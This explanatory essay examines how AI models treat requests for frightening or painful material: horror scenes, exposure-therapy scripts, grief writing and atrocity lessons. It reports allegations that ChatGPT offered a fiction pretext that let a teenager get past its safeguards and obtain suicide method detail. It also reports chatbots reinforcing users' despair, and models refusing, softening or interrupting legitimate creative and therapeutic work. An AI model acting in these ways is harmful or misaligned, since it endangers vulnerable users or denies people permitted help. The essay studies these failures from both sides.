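# Content meant to disturb: how AI models handle horror, exposure therapy, grief work and the teaching of atrocity

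## What it means to ask for frightening or painful material

Disturbing content is text, images or speech that a person asks a model to produce because it frightens, hurts or shocks. Examples include horror fiction, scripts for treating phobias, imagined conversations with the dead and lessons about mass killing. The companies behind products such as ChatGPT train their models to respond cautiously to violence and to anything that might make a vulnerable person worse, so these requests trigger safeguards built for other cases. Most people who ask for such material want the distress to serve a purpose, but a model has little information to distinguish them from people who are at risk or who pose a threat to others.

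Four requests show the range. A novelist wants a killing narrated by the victim, without relief such as a rescue, a cut to the next morning or a consoling last thought. A therapist has a patient with an obsessive fear of harming her child, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder in which the thought horrifies the person who has it. The therapist asks for a ten-step exposure hierarchy, which is a list of feared situations ordered from mild to severe, and a script to guide the patient through imagining the worst of them. A widower wants to write an imagined last conversation with his wife, including what he failed to say to her in hospital. A teacher wants a lesson on a massacre that sets a perpetrator's written order beside a survivor's testimony.

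### Discomfort, distress and harm

A reply that left all four people feeling fine would be useless to them. But each can use only so much unpleasant feeling, and people use the word "upsetting" for material on both sides of that limit. Discomfort is unpleasant feeling that a person wants, or accepts for the sake of something else. Distress is more unpleasant feeling than the person can use. Harm is lasting damage, to the person or to someone else.

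People often seek out discomfort for good reasons. Baer, Crane and colleagues (2019), in *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs*, describe a childbirth course that uses discomfort to teach. Participants hold ice cubes for 60 seconds, about the length of a contraction, while they attend to their breathing and the sensations in their hands. Medical students also have to encounter suffering to learn medicine, and *Trigger warnings in medical student education*, a review of the research, treats discomfort with course material as a good opportunity for learning. Some researchers call the right amount of stress "eustress".

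Beyond a certain point, the fear or pain someone asked for gets in the way of the purpose it was meant to serve. In *Medical students' views on the value of trigger warnings in education*, an interview study, one student described a reaction so strong that "it becomes very difficult to stay with the thread" of the class. This reaction counts as distress mainly because the student lost the thread, and less because the feeling was strong. That complicates the evidence, because on the usual measure, the Subjective Units of Distress Scale (SUDS), people rate only how strong the feeling is, from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100. A patient who rates a planned exercise at 8 out of 10 may be getting what the treatment calls for, while a student at 5 may have stopped taking anything in.

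Baer and colleagues start from an earlier definition of harm used in psychotherapy research: "a sustained deterioration that is caused directly by the psychological intervention". They also use a scale of unwanted events, which runs from mild events with no consequences, through distressing events and those that need countermeasures, to events that cause lasting damage, put the patient in hospital or threaten life. They do not count mild or merely distressing events as harm. Tears at the end of a session therefore do not show whether it did harm. To judge that, an observer has to check on the person weeks later and ask how they would have fared without the session. Large studies consistently find that between 3 and 10 percent of clients get worse even during professional psychotherapy, although the treatment does not cause every such decline.

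The same passage can have all of these effects, depending on who reads it. In one passage of the novelist's book, the victim describes the knife and the locked door. A reader who bought the novel for the dread feels it and keeps reading. Another reader, whose brother was stabbed to death, is remembering the hospital corridor so vividly by the third line that they have no idea what the passage was about. A third, who was already thinking about suicide, finds the victim's resignation persuasive and is still worse a month later.

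Kimble, Flack and colleagues came close to testing this in *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* (2021). They recruited 355 undergraduates at four American universities and assigned 319 of them passages from Toni Morrison's novel *The Bluest Eye* that depict physical and sexual assault. All 319 could switch to a harmless passage from the same book without penalty, but 305 read the assault passages, including 126 of the 130 who had been assaulted themselves. Right after reading, average distress ratings (SUDS) were between 5.1 and 5.6 out of 10, with no difference between students who had been assaulted and those who had not. Two days later the averages were below 3. Students whose questionnaire scores pointed to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) gave higher ratings throughout, but their trauma symptoms were no worse after two weeks than before the reading.

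So the same pages distressed some readers more than others, and for most the distress passed quickly. The study provides weaker evidence about harm. Only 24 students with probable PTSD remained in the two-week comparison, too few to detect a rare bad outcome. The researchers also took no SUDS distress rating before the reading, so it is unclear how much of those students' higher ratings came from reading Morrison. The passages were also mostly not graphic.

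Evidence for harm comes from more explicit material and is much disputed. In 2017, the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why* showed a teenage girl's suicide in detail. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* (Guinovart, Cobo and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 27 studies of the series' effects. Some viewers attached less stigma to suicide and were more willing to seek help after watching, while some vulnerable viewers reported more severe suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Among the reviewed studies, Bridge and colleagues counted 195 more suicides than expected among Americans aged 10 to 17 in the nine months after the release. Romer found no effect on youth suicides after removing seasonal patterns and longer trends. Guinovart and colleagues conclude that the research cannot establish whether the series caused these changes. The possible harm is serious enough to plan for, and an average across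 all viewers would hide it because it concerns a small group.

### How a product comes to answer or not

In a commercial AI product, whether the novelist gets the scene depends on the model's trained behaviour, the instructions from whoever built the application and, usually, filters that run separately from the model.

During training, a model produces replies, people or other models score them against its developer's policies, and the kinds of reply that score well become more likely. A refusal learned this way is a tendency, and it may carry over badly to requests unlike those in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's published rules for its models, acknowledges that training can never cover every situation and that a model can learn the right output for the wrong reason.

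Whether graders judge the prompt or the reply also matters, because a model that learns to refuse whole kinds of prompt will refuse novelists as well as murderers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes an approach that judges the reply, based on whether it is safe and how helpful it is. To test the approach, the researchers had a reasoning model mark each reply as safe or unsafe and rate its helpfulness from 1 to 4. They also sorted the prompts by apparent intent into benign, malicious and "dual-use". A dual-use prompt looks legitimate but could lead to harm depending on operational detail, meaning information that would help someone carry out a harmful act. A request for a fictional killing can fall into this group. The researchers sorted the prompts without looking at the replies, and they acknowledge that their labels leaned conservative, with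 some arguably dual-use prompts marked as malicious.

The operator, which OpenAI calls the developer, is the company that builds an application on top of a model. It can place standing instructions ahead of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks these instructions above the user's requests and below limits that only OpenAI can set. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this order fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 revision. One model can therefore respond quite differently to the same request in different products. It may give the therapist the whole script in a clinical tool whose operator has told it to expect licensed staff, but politely decline the same request in a children's homework app. The model acts on the operator's description without verifying it. OpenAI notes that in applications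 built by outside developers, the model cannot even determine whether there is a user separate from the developer.

Filters, also called classifiers or safeguard models, are separate programs that score text or images for signs of prohibited content. Some check what the user sends and others check what the model produces, and a high score can block either. They are not part of the model's own rules. OpenAI notes that its Spec "describes the model, not the entire product", and lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the other layers. Lan Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied the moderation policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation. Users reported that explanations for a block were often generic and gave little idea of what had gone wrong. The novelist therefore has to guess what to change. Explaining more about the book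 may change the model's reply, but a filter just scores the explanation as additional text.

### Why a filter cannot read purpose

A filter's instructions can define its task narrowly. In one set-up in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a paper on safety classifiers, the instructions count any attempt to "create discriminatory, violent, hateful, or sexual content" as harmful and allow a one-word verdict. Read literally, they would classify the novelist's killing scene as harmful, and probably the therapist's script too. The paper compares this with a version in which the classifier must write a sentence about the user's intent before giving a verdict, and finds that training on intent improves classification.

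That helps when the wording indicates the purpose, but often it doesn't. "I am standing over her bed with the knife" could be a line of the therapist's script, a sentence in a thriller or a confession. A filter gives the same text the same score, so any threshold allows all three or blocks all three. Showing the filter the whole conversation helps only as far as the conversation contains evidence of purpose, and a user can make that evidence up by offering a pretext, a stated purpose that is not the real one.

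*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguard models in Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that filters that could see the user's prompt were more likely to flag a reply when the prompt looked harmful, even if the reply was harmless. Even the best filter on the test tended to underrate harmful replies to innocent-looking prompts. Such a filter is more likely to flag a harmless scene if the request is lurid, and to miss something dangerous if the request is bland.

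Filters are better suited to detecting operational detail than to judging frightening material, because operational detail is a property of the text. A working recipe for a poison works no matter who asked for it. A passage can be frightening without equipping anyone to do harm, and a filter has some chance of detecting whether it does equip them without knowing anything about the reader.

A model usually has more context than a filter that scores a single message. It can draw on the earlier conversation, the operator's instructions and sometimes memories of previous sessions. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec added a subsection on using such context to understand what people intend. But by OpenAI's own account, a model rarely has full information about the user's situation or intent,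 or about what safeguards exist outside it. For example, it cannot detect that a widower's daughter is in the next room or that a therapist has a supervisor.

### Four ways to go wrong

Refusal, whether by the model or a filter, is the easiest failure to notice. Fiction writers in the University of Chicago study complained that violence was blocked in historical and fantasy stories, and that identical requests passed one day and failed another. One user described being "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings, and then just not using it". People post on Reddit when something annoys them, so these complaints can't be used to estimate how common refusals are. But they are consistent with *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025), an analysis of app reviews in which the most frequent complaint about moderation was that harmless prompts were blocked.

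Softening is harder to catch, because the model still answers but takes out the fear, pain or moral darkness that the person asked for. The novelist's victim loses consciousness before the knife arrives. The exposure hierarchy stops at step six, the dead wife is endlessly forgiving, and the perpetrator's order becomes a sentence about "tragic events". The novelist will spot the change at once, but a sixteen-year-old in the teacher's class has no original to compare it with. OpenAI's revised Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, objects to a model that "privately decides" what a person really wants and so risks paternalism, as a model does when it softens material without saying so.

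Therapists worked with frightening material long before chatbots did. In exposure therapy, patients face what they fear in planned steps, and the clinician has to watch them be afraid. *Clinician Maladaptive Anxious Avoidance in the Context of Implementation of Evidence-Based Interventions* describes clinicians who find this hard to bear and so make the exercise easier or abandon it. Both clinician and patient feel better immediately, but the patient may leave more convinced that the fear was too much to handle.

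A model can fail the person by abandoning the exercise midway to calm them or list crisis lines. The widower, for example, may have just reached the thing he never said when the model replies with a telephone number. Dunning, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *When Attempts to Help Backfire*, argue that ending an exposure early because a child is upset can reinforce the thought "I cannot handle this". Their case rests on theory and clinical anecdote, and they found no research on direct harm from exposure in childhood anxiety treatment. But if the widower writes that he has pills on the table and means to join her tonight, the model should stop the exercise and give him the number.

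The remaining failure is supplying material that does harm. The novelist's scene might contain a method that works in real life, or the imagined wife might ask her husband to follow her into death. The danger in the therapist's request may lie entirely outside the text. *Support on four paws*, the protocol for a trial with people with spider phobia, defines exposure as confronting what causes strong discomfort "in an objectively safe environment". A script about harming a child meets that condition if the patient has an obsession and the child is safe, but if she intends harm, the script lets her rehearse it.

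A reply can fail in two of these ways at once, so looking for the right point on a single scale from refusal to harm misses some failures. For example, a model can remove all the terror from a murder scene but leave in the dose of poison, which would help only a poisoner.

Those who argue for caution worry about the reader the model cannot see, and would rather disappoint many people than do lasting damage to a few. Artists answer that fear and moral darkness are essential to their work, so a softened horror scene is a bad one. Clinicians, including those who treat grief, use painful feelings as part of treatment, and want someone who knows the patient to plan and monitor the process. Memorial educators hold that students should learn about atrocity through real documents and people's own accounts, chosen with care and never just to shock.

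## The case for caution

An AI model cannot see who is asking or check the reason they give, whereas a novelist's editor knows the novelist and a therapist has met the patient. When a company such as OpenAI, whose ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, decides how its model will treat a kind of request, the decision applies to everyone who sends one. Some of those people are children, and a few are thinking about killing themselves. People who argue for caution conclude that when in doubt, the model should refuse or at least hold something back.

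### Rare harm at large scale

Suppose that a million people a week ask for a scene in which a character dies by suicide, and that for one in 100,000 of them, a full answer leads to a death that a refusal would have prevented. Nobody knows the real numbers. With these, answering everyone would lead to ten avoidable deaths a week, while refusing everyone would leave about a million people without the scene they asked for. The deaths would be irreversible, whereas most of the people refused could write the scene themselves or tell the story another way.

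In general, refusing does less damage than answering when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, where p is the share of people for whom the answer does grave harm that a refusal would have prevented, H is the size of that harm, and B is the average benefit that everyone else loses if the model refuses. When p is small, the harm has to be more than about 1/p times the benefit, so in the example one death has to outweigh 100,000 lost scenes. Many people would say it does, but they might hesitate if each of the 100,000 had lost a step in the treatment of a disabling fear.

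The number of users does not appear in the inequality, because scale multiplies both the lost scenes and the deaths. But scale does make a rare harm more certain to happen. A therapist could work for forty years without seeing a one-in-100,000 disaster, but a company with a billion users should expect one. Scale also spreads mistakes. A therapist's bad judgement affects only that therapist's patients, whereas a weakness in a model is present in every conversation, and anyone who finds a wording that gets past the safeguards can publish it.

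### How a conversation drifts

The sum above treats each request separately, but a role-play can last for hours. The model generates every reply from the conversation so far, so a line that would be alarming as an opening request can seem natural by the hundredth message. If the model is playing a cruel or despairing character, staying in character also means giving cruel or despairing replies. A vulnerable person can therefore move from a sad story to a plan in steps that are each too small to trigger a refusal.

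According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), OpenAI has acknowledged that a long chat can leave some of its protections inactive and said it was trying to fix this. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 27 models on medical questions in which the median safety score fell from 9.5 to 5.0 over the course of a conversation. Because the testers were trying to break the models, the result shows that safeguards weaken under pressure, but not how often ordinary users end up in danger.

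### What the Raine family alleges

The lawsuit most directly relevant to fiction concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They alleged, in the words of Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), that ChatGPT had "validated, encouraged and assisted" him in planning his death.

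This account comes from allegations in the family's *First Amended Complaint*. In March 2025, Adam asked ChatGPT about ways to die. It offered to help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle", and added that it was there for him if he had personal reasons. The family argues that this taught him how to get past the safeguards. When he asked his next question, ChatGPT at first resisted and listed crisis resources. He replied that he was building a character, and it then allegedly gave him operational detail. He made his first suicide attempt soon afterwards.

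If this account is right, the model suggested a pretext that then worked. The family also alleges that ChatGPT's memory held Adam's age, that he had been telling it about suicidal thoughts for months, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with over 90 percent confidence. If so, the model's inability to see who was asking doesn't explain the failure. An opponent of blanket refusals can say that the model only had to use the information it already had, and that a novelist with no such history is a different case. A defender of caution can answer that the model had all that context and still accepted one sentence about a character, so a simpler rule would have been safer.

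The family claims that ChatGPT had a rule to refuse any discussion of self-harm when OpenAI released it in 2022. In May 2024 OpenAI allegedly replaced this with an instruction to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". The family says that in February 2025 the company took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. They say the motive was to keep people using the product. A flat refusal would have kept the model from supplying the detail, but nobody can know whether Adam would then have gone to his mother or to a search engine.

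OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in a November 2025 court filing, the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described risk factors going back several years before he used it. OpenAI also argues that the full chat history supports its account. The family's lawyers chose the passages made public in the complaint.

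### Other deaths and where the cases stand

In February 2026 a California court grouped the Raine suit with others against OpenAI so that one judge could handle them together (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The order covered twelve cases (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026), and by 1 December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible was still an open question that day (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). The original suits arose from GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, so they bear less directly on how its newer models behave.

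One of the newer lawsuits concerns dark material more directly. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide, and his family alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led him to it. His father told KQED that the conversations made his son believe a person of his character was bound to suffer. The alleged harm came from an idea, which a safeguard against operational detail alone would not have blocked. Blocking every conversation about suffering and the good life would also block students who are reading Aristotle.

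Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly allege that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, and their examples include encouraging, or failing to discourage, violence and suicide. The states could win by proving that OpenAI misled parents, which would not settle how a model should answer a request for something frightening.

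The best-known case from role-play involves Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters. A 14-year-old boy in Florida took his own life in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) says that he had become deeply attached to the chatbot and that it allegedly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. His mother sued Character.AI and Google that October. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no trial determined whether the chatbot caused his death.

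### Measuring harm with simulated users

Lawsuits cannot show how common such harm is. Qiu and colleagues studied the problem with simulated users, which put no real person at risk. OpenAI's GPT-4o played patients with depression, delusions or psychosis, using anonymised profiles that clinical psychologists had curated. The simulated patients talked to four popular Character.AI characters: a person possessed by a demon, the Joker, a sadist named Sukuna and a domineering chief executive named Alex Volkov. Each conversation ran for ten rounds, and GPT-4o filled in a standard symptom questionnaire as the patient before and after.

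The researchers report that mental state deteriorated in more than 34.4 percent of the simulations. That figure is the lowest of six averages and covers only depression in one of the two chat styles they tested. The other five ranged from 39.6 percent to 94.8 percent, and the rates were highest for delusions. Suhas and colleagues repeat 34.4 percent as if it were the rate for all the conversations.

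The researchers counted any rise in a patient's score as deterioration, even a single point on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27. They considered a rise of five points clinically meaningful. By that stricter test, the deterioration rate ranged from 0 to 29.2 percent, depending on the character and chat style. The highest rate, for the chief executive, was 7 out of 24 conversations.

Because the patients were simulated, even the stricter numbers are based on GPT-4o's guesses about how such a person would answer. The depression questionnaire asks about the past two weeks, but each simulated patient had only ten rounds of chat to draw on. A separate program steered the conversations towards ethically sensitive subjects to look for weak points, so they were probably rougher than most real ones. All four characters were dark or domineering, and without a harmless one for comparison, it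 is unclear how much the scores would have risen after an ordinary chat.

The transcripts are more useful than the percentages. The researchers had GPT-4o review the conversations that went badly, and it found that characters had reinforced the patients' low opinion of themselves and encouraged them to withdraw from other people. This is good evidence that a popular character can respond to despair in a way that no counsellor would. It doesn't show how often real users are harmed, since they can get bored, decide not to take the Joker seriously or call a friend.

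Qiu and colleagues also tested a guard program that reviews the conversation every three turns and advises the character on what to say next. In two of the riskier set-ups, 9.4 and 4.2 percent of simulated patients had symptom scores that worsened by at least five points without the guard, and none did with it. The guard toned down the character's language but left the character in place, so caution doesn't have to mean refusal. However, symptom scores don't measure whether the softened character would still frighten someone who came for a scary demon.

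### Exposure without a clinician

Clinicians have their own reasons to worry about frightening material on demand. A therapist planning exposure chooses a step the patient can bear, watches how they respond and changes the plan if necessary. A model asked for the worst scene on someone's list of fears has only the text to go by. If the scene is too strong, the person may panic and close the window, ending the exposure too early. Even a well-chosen scene can fail if the person then asks repeatedly whether they are dangerous and the model reassures them every time.

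One writer with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) describes something like the second problem in Prospect's *Why I should never have used ChatGPT as an OCD therapist* (2025). After the writer's therapist retired, ChatGPT's warm replies calmed a panic attack, and the writer kept going back despite knowing that seeking reassurance online was a compulsion. Weeks later, ChatGPT was encouraging the rumination the writer needed to stop, and it had repeatedly advised a drastic life choice the writer did not want to make. This is a single account, and it did not involve a frightening script. It supports caution about unsupervised treatment, but it also counts against the view that a gentler reply is always safer.

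*The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, 2026), a review of generative AI in mental health care, describes a similar danger in chatbots that agree too readily. A therapist sometimes disagrees with a patient on purpose, so that the patient can see their view as one among several. A chatbot tends to mirror the user, which can strengthen a harmful belief or even a delusion. The review also lists dependency and poor crisis management among the main risks, and recommends that clinicians supervise the tools closely.

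Trials of therapy chatbots show benefits. In one trial the reviewers describe, 210 people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders either used a purpose-built chatbot for a month or went on a waiting list, and the chatbot group improved more. But a waiting list is a weak comparison, and everyone knew which group they were in. Trials like this also usually exclude severely ill people, such as those who are actively suicidal or psychotic. Their results therefore cover the people least likely to come to harm, although anyone can use a public chatbot.

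Researchers have also often failed to check for harm. Suhas and colleagues cite a review which found that only 18 percent of studies with real clients had a procedure for detecting acute risk such as self-harm, and only 16 percent screened the model's output for replies that could set treatment back. A trial that reports no serious harm is much less reassuring if the researchers had no way to detect it.

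### The people whom caution hurts

The main reply to these arguments is that caution also harms people, and those harms are harder to count. If someone dies after a chatbot answered them, there is a transcript, a grieving family and sometimes a lawsuit, but nobody keeps a record when a model refuses to write an exposure script and the patient puts off treatment for another year. A company that learns mainly from lawsuits will therefore become more cautious whether or not that helps people.

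Suhas and colleagues make this argument about therapy. They gave four models scripted treatment scenarios and concluded that safety training itself interferes with treatment. For example, the models interrupted imaginal exposure, in which a patient vividly retells a trauma, to calm the patient down. A panel of AI models scored the replies, so this evidence also comes from a simulation. It shows that the models departed from the treatment, but not how this would affect patients.

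The reply also changes the inequality. Only harm that a refusal would have prevented counts towards p, so p is smaller if the person can find the same material in a library. A refusal can also do harm, for instance if a suicidal person takes it as one more rejection and stops confiding in anyone. B includes much more than lost entertainment if some of the people refused were trying to get well.

### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

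The argument is strongest in an acute crisis, because p is no longer small. For the widower with pills on the table, for example, p is far higher than one in 100,000.

The case for caution is also strong for operational detail, whatever the stated purpose, because the content loses so little without it. A poisoning scene has to convince readers, but it can do that without giving the dose. The novelist can keep the victim's terror and leave out the one line that would help someone poison a real person.

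The case for caution with minors is strongest for long private role-play. Teenagers have less experience than adults in judging what a character says, and their parents may not know about the role-play. The disputed evidence on *13 Reasons Why* also concerned young viewers and a suicide shown in detail. A lesson about a massacre is different because a teacher has chosen the material and is in the room. Age rules that treated the two alike would keep testimony about atrocities from students in order to protect them from the risks of private role-play.

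The case for caution is weakest for adults who read or write fiction. For most of the students who read about assault in the study by Kimble and colleagues, the distress soon passed. That result is less reassuring about an adult who role-plays with a chatbot every night, because a chatbot adapts to its user in a way that a printed page doesn't. A novelist who wants one killing scene probably faces very little risk, and many published novels already contain such scenes. A model can reasonably suggest telling the story another way if the scene would include instructions for causing harm, but if the concern is the dread, that change may make it a different book.

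## The case for frightening art

Many adults pay to be frightened. *The role of excitement and enjoyment through subjective evaluation of horror film* puts horror's share of the film market at 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 1995. Mathias Clasen, who studies horror at Aarhus University in Denmark, surveyed Americans with his colleagues and found that 55 percent enjoyed horror, 28 percent did not and 17 percent were undecided, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Horror artists argue that people who enjoy the genre come for the fear, so an AI tool that removes it has done the job badly, however safe the result.

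### Why people enjoy being frightened

People normally avoid things that frighten and disgust them, yet they seek out horror and say they enjoy it. Philosophers call this the paradox of horror. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?* (Martin, 2019), a review of the psychological research, begins with David Hume's eighteenth-century remark that audiences take an "unaccountable pleasure" in the sorrow, terror and anxiety of a well-written tragedy.

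The philosopher Noël Carroll gave the best-known modern answer in *The Philosophy of Horror* (1990), arguing that audiences enjoy the discovery and put up with the fear. He says a horror story needs a monster, a being that cannot exist according to science and doesn't fit our categories. A vampire is both dead and alive, and a werewolf is both man and animal. This mixture both disgusts people and makes them curious. Horror plots build on that curiosity. Someone notices strange signs and works out what is behind them, nobody believes it, and the characters have to prove that the monster exists before they can fight it. Audiences enjoy following this process, and they accept fear and disgust as part of a story about something so fascinating.

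Martin objects that Carroll's definition leaves out films that almost everyone calls horror. *The Silence of the Lambs* has human killers, and Carroll himself classes *Psycho* as a tale of terror. Martin also notes that Chewbacca, the furry alien in *Star Wars*, defies science without turning the film into horror. Carroll had already answered that the other characters treat Chewbacca as a friend, whereas characters in horror recoil from the monster. The objection about human killers is harder to answer, and it applies to the novelist who wants a killing narrated by the victim. The killer is a man with a knife, and readers may know from the first page that the victim dies, so if the scene still grips them, the reason isn't curiosity about an impossible creature.

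A rival answer is that uncertainty is part of the pleasure. *Surfing uncertainty with screams* applies predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly guesses what will happen next and corrects itself when it is wrong. The theory holds that people feel good when they reduce prediction error, the gap between guess and outcome, faster than they expected to. Viewers have no error to reduce in a predictable film and no way to reduce it in a chaotic one. A good horror film falls between the two, so viewers keep getting slightly better at handling something alarming. They may also learn about dangers they haven't met. When the pandemic began in 2020, *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a deadly virus, became one of the ten most rented films.

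The psychologist Paul Rozin argues that people can enjoy a negative feeling when they know it is safe. He calls this benign masochism. His standard example is chilli, which burns the mouth and makes the body react as if it were injured. The eater knows there is no injury and comes to enjoy the mismatch. Many people like the burn best just below the point where they can't stand it. Sad songs, roller coasters and horror films can give the same kind of pleasure.

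Benign masochism depends on the person knowing that they are safe. Someone reading a murder scene in bed usually knows this. A reader whose brother was stabbed to death may not feel safe, and a reader who is thinking about suicide is in danger. Rozin's theory of benign masochism gives no reason to expect that these two readers will get any pleasure from the scene, only the unpleasant feeling. An artist who uses the theory to defend horror can't apply that defence to every reader.

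### What a story loses without dread

Artists also hold that depicting something is not endorsing it. In Nabokov's *Lolita*, a child abuser defends himself wittily and at length, and a careful reader gradually learns to see through him. If an editor had removed his charm to make the condemnation plainer, readers would have learned less about how such a man gets away with abuse. Likewise, a writer can't portray a killer who enjoys killing or a camp commandant who is proud of his work if every villain has to sound ashamed.

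Some works do endorse what they depict, such as Nazi propaganda films or a story written to make a massacre look glorious. The artists' principle is only that a cruel passage doesn't by itself show whether the work as a whole endorses cruelty. Judging that requires reading the rest of the work, which a novelist who works scene by scene may never show the model. The principle doesn't protect operational detail either, because a book that condemns poisoning can still teach readers how to poison someone.

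Writers also complain about models adding relief. If a model rescues every character as soon as they are in real danger, readers soon learn that nothing bad will happen, and they stop being afraid even in scenes the model left alone. Other stories depend on having no relief at all. *Nineteen Eighty-Four* ends with Winston Smith loving Big Brother. If he escaped on the last page, the book would no longer show that torture can destroy a person's loyalties.

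Audiences do like relief, though. Martin describes an early experiment in which people watched programmes that varied in suspense and in whether the ending resolved it. Viewers preferred suspenseful programmes with a resolved ending, but they also rated suspenseful programmes highly when the ending was left open. This is some evidence for happy endings, but it doesn't support taking the danger out of the middle, because the relief pleased people who had first had something to worry about. The experiment also measured only how much people liked a programme, and a writer may have reasons to leave an audience unhappy.

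### Measuring fear in a haunted house

Ethics rules limit how badly researchers can scare people in a laboratory, so some study fear in places where people pay to be scared. Clasen and Marc Andersen work at Aarhus University's Recreational Fear Lab, which studies fear that people enjoy. Much of the lab's research takes place at Dystopia, a commercial haunted house in the Danish town of Vejle, where actors playing zombies, killer clowns and the like frighten visitors as they walk through nearly 50 rooms.

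In the lab's best-known study, *Playing With Fear* (2020), Andersen and colleagues fitted 110 visitors aged 12 to 57 with heart-rate monitors, filmed them at the scariest points and asked how frightened they had been and how much they had enjoyed it. Enjoyment rose with fear up to a middle level and then fell. In the heart-rate data, large swings increased steadily with fear, while enjoyment was highest at a middle level of small fluctuations. The Association for Psychological Science's *Haunted House Researchers Investigate Playing with Fear* describes the middle level of fear as a fine line, different for each person, between fun and an unpleasant experience.

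If the curve applies to reading, softening a scene would improve it for readers past their peak and spoil it for those who haven't reached theirs. A model that always softens treats every reader as past the peak, and one that makes everything as gruesome as possible makes the opposite mistake. Horror writers know to avoid this second mistake, so they build up to their worst scenes.

The curve also bears on the paradox. If people only put up with fear for the sake of a good story, they should enjoy themselves less as it rises, but up to the middle of the scale they enjoyed themselves more. Carroll could reply that the scarier rooms were also more fascinating, and ratings of fear and enjoyment can't settle that. Clasen's survey supports the haunted house finding. When asked to imagine scary entertainment, people who love horror and people who hate it expected about the same amount of fear,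 but those who love it expected far more joy, so horror fans do not seem to be people who simply don't get scared.

Andersen and colleagues did not assign visitors to a milder or harsher version of the house, so they cannot show that changing the level of fear would change the enjoyment. A visitor who was cold, tired and keen to go home might have rated the fear high and the fun low for reasons unrelated to the actors. All the visitors had also chosen to be there.

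Company seems to matter as well. In a California Institute of Technology study summarised in *Pandora's Box*, 156 people went through a 17-room haunted house in small groups for half an hour. They wore wristbands that measured sweat on the skin, a sign of bodily arousal, and people who went in with more friends had higher arousal throughout. Aarhus University's *Recreational Fear 101* cites a study in which 32 percent of people liked horror only in certain contexts, for instance with friends they trusted. A person who asks a chatbot for a horror story late at night may have nobody to laugh with afterwards. Results from a group outing may not apply to someone alone, though that doesn't make the story dangerous.

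People may also feel better after a scare. The sociologist Margee Kerr and a colleague at the University of Pittsburgh set up a laboratory in the basement of a haunted attraction. They found that visitors came out happier and less stressed, with a drop in brain activity that resembled the effects of meditation. The researchers recruited people who had already bought tickets, according to Popular Science's *Scientists set up a haunted lab*. Someone pressured into going by friends might have come out feeling worse.

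### Newer studies of chosen fear

Research from 2025 and 2026 has added more evidence about who enjoys fear than about whether it benefits them. Petrova (2025), in *The psychology of scary fun*, reports a study in which the vast majority of children enjoyed activities that were both scary and fun. That makes it hard to treat a taste for fear as a warning sign in a child, but a game of chase in the dark is very different from a graphic depiction of a killing. Dolan (2026), in *The benefits of frightening activities depend on what you do afterward*, describes another study, in which people who went through something frightening together felt closer to one another. Feeling closer did not by itself mean the relationship had grown stronger, and what people did afterwards seemed to matter.

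In September 2026 the Recreational Fear Lab published an account of a study at Dystopia that compared how visitors expected to feel with how they felt. Visitors often expected to feel worse than they did, and discomfort with uncertainty affected their experience. The lab suggests that people who always avoid uncertainty get fewer chances to find out that it can be bearable or even fun. A model that softens a scene also relies on a prediction of how someone will feel, with much less information about the reader than these visitors had about themselves. However, these visitors chose to go despite their expectations, and people who stayed home because they expected to feel even worse might have been right.

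### Do horror fans cope better?

Some researchers think horror gives people practice in handling fear. Scrivner, Johnson and colleagues (2020) tested part of this idea in *Pandemic practice*, a survey of 310 people during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They asked people which films they liked and how they were coping. Horror fans reported less psychological distress than other respondents. Fans of "prepper" films, in which society collapses, reported being better prepared. People with more morbid curiosity, an interest in dangerous and unpleasant things, showed more positive resilience, such as still being able to enjoy life.

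The researchers suggest that horror fans had practised calming themselves down, but the survey cannot confirm this. People who are hard to rattle may enjoy horror and also cope well with a pandemic, in which case they would have coped just as well without the films. Scrivner acknowledged in the PsyPost article *Horror fandom linked to reduced psychological distress amid the COVID-19 pandemic* that the study does not "say anything about the mechanism". The participants also rated their own distress, and horror fans may be less willing than others to admit to it.

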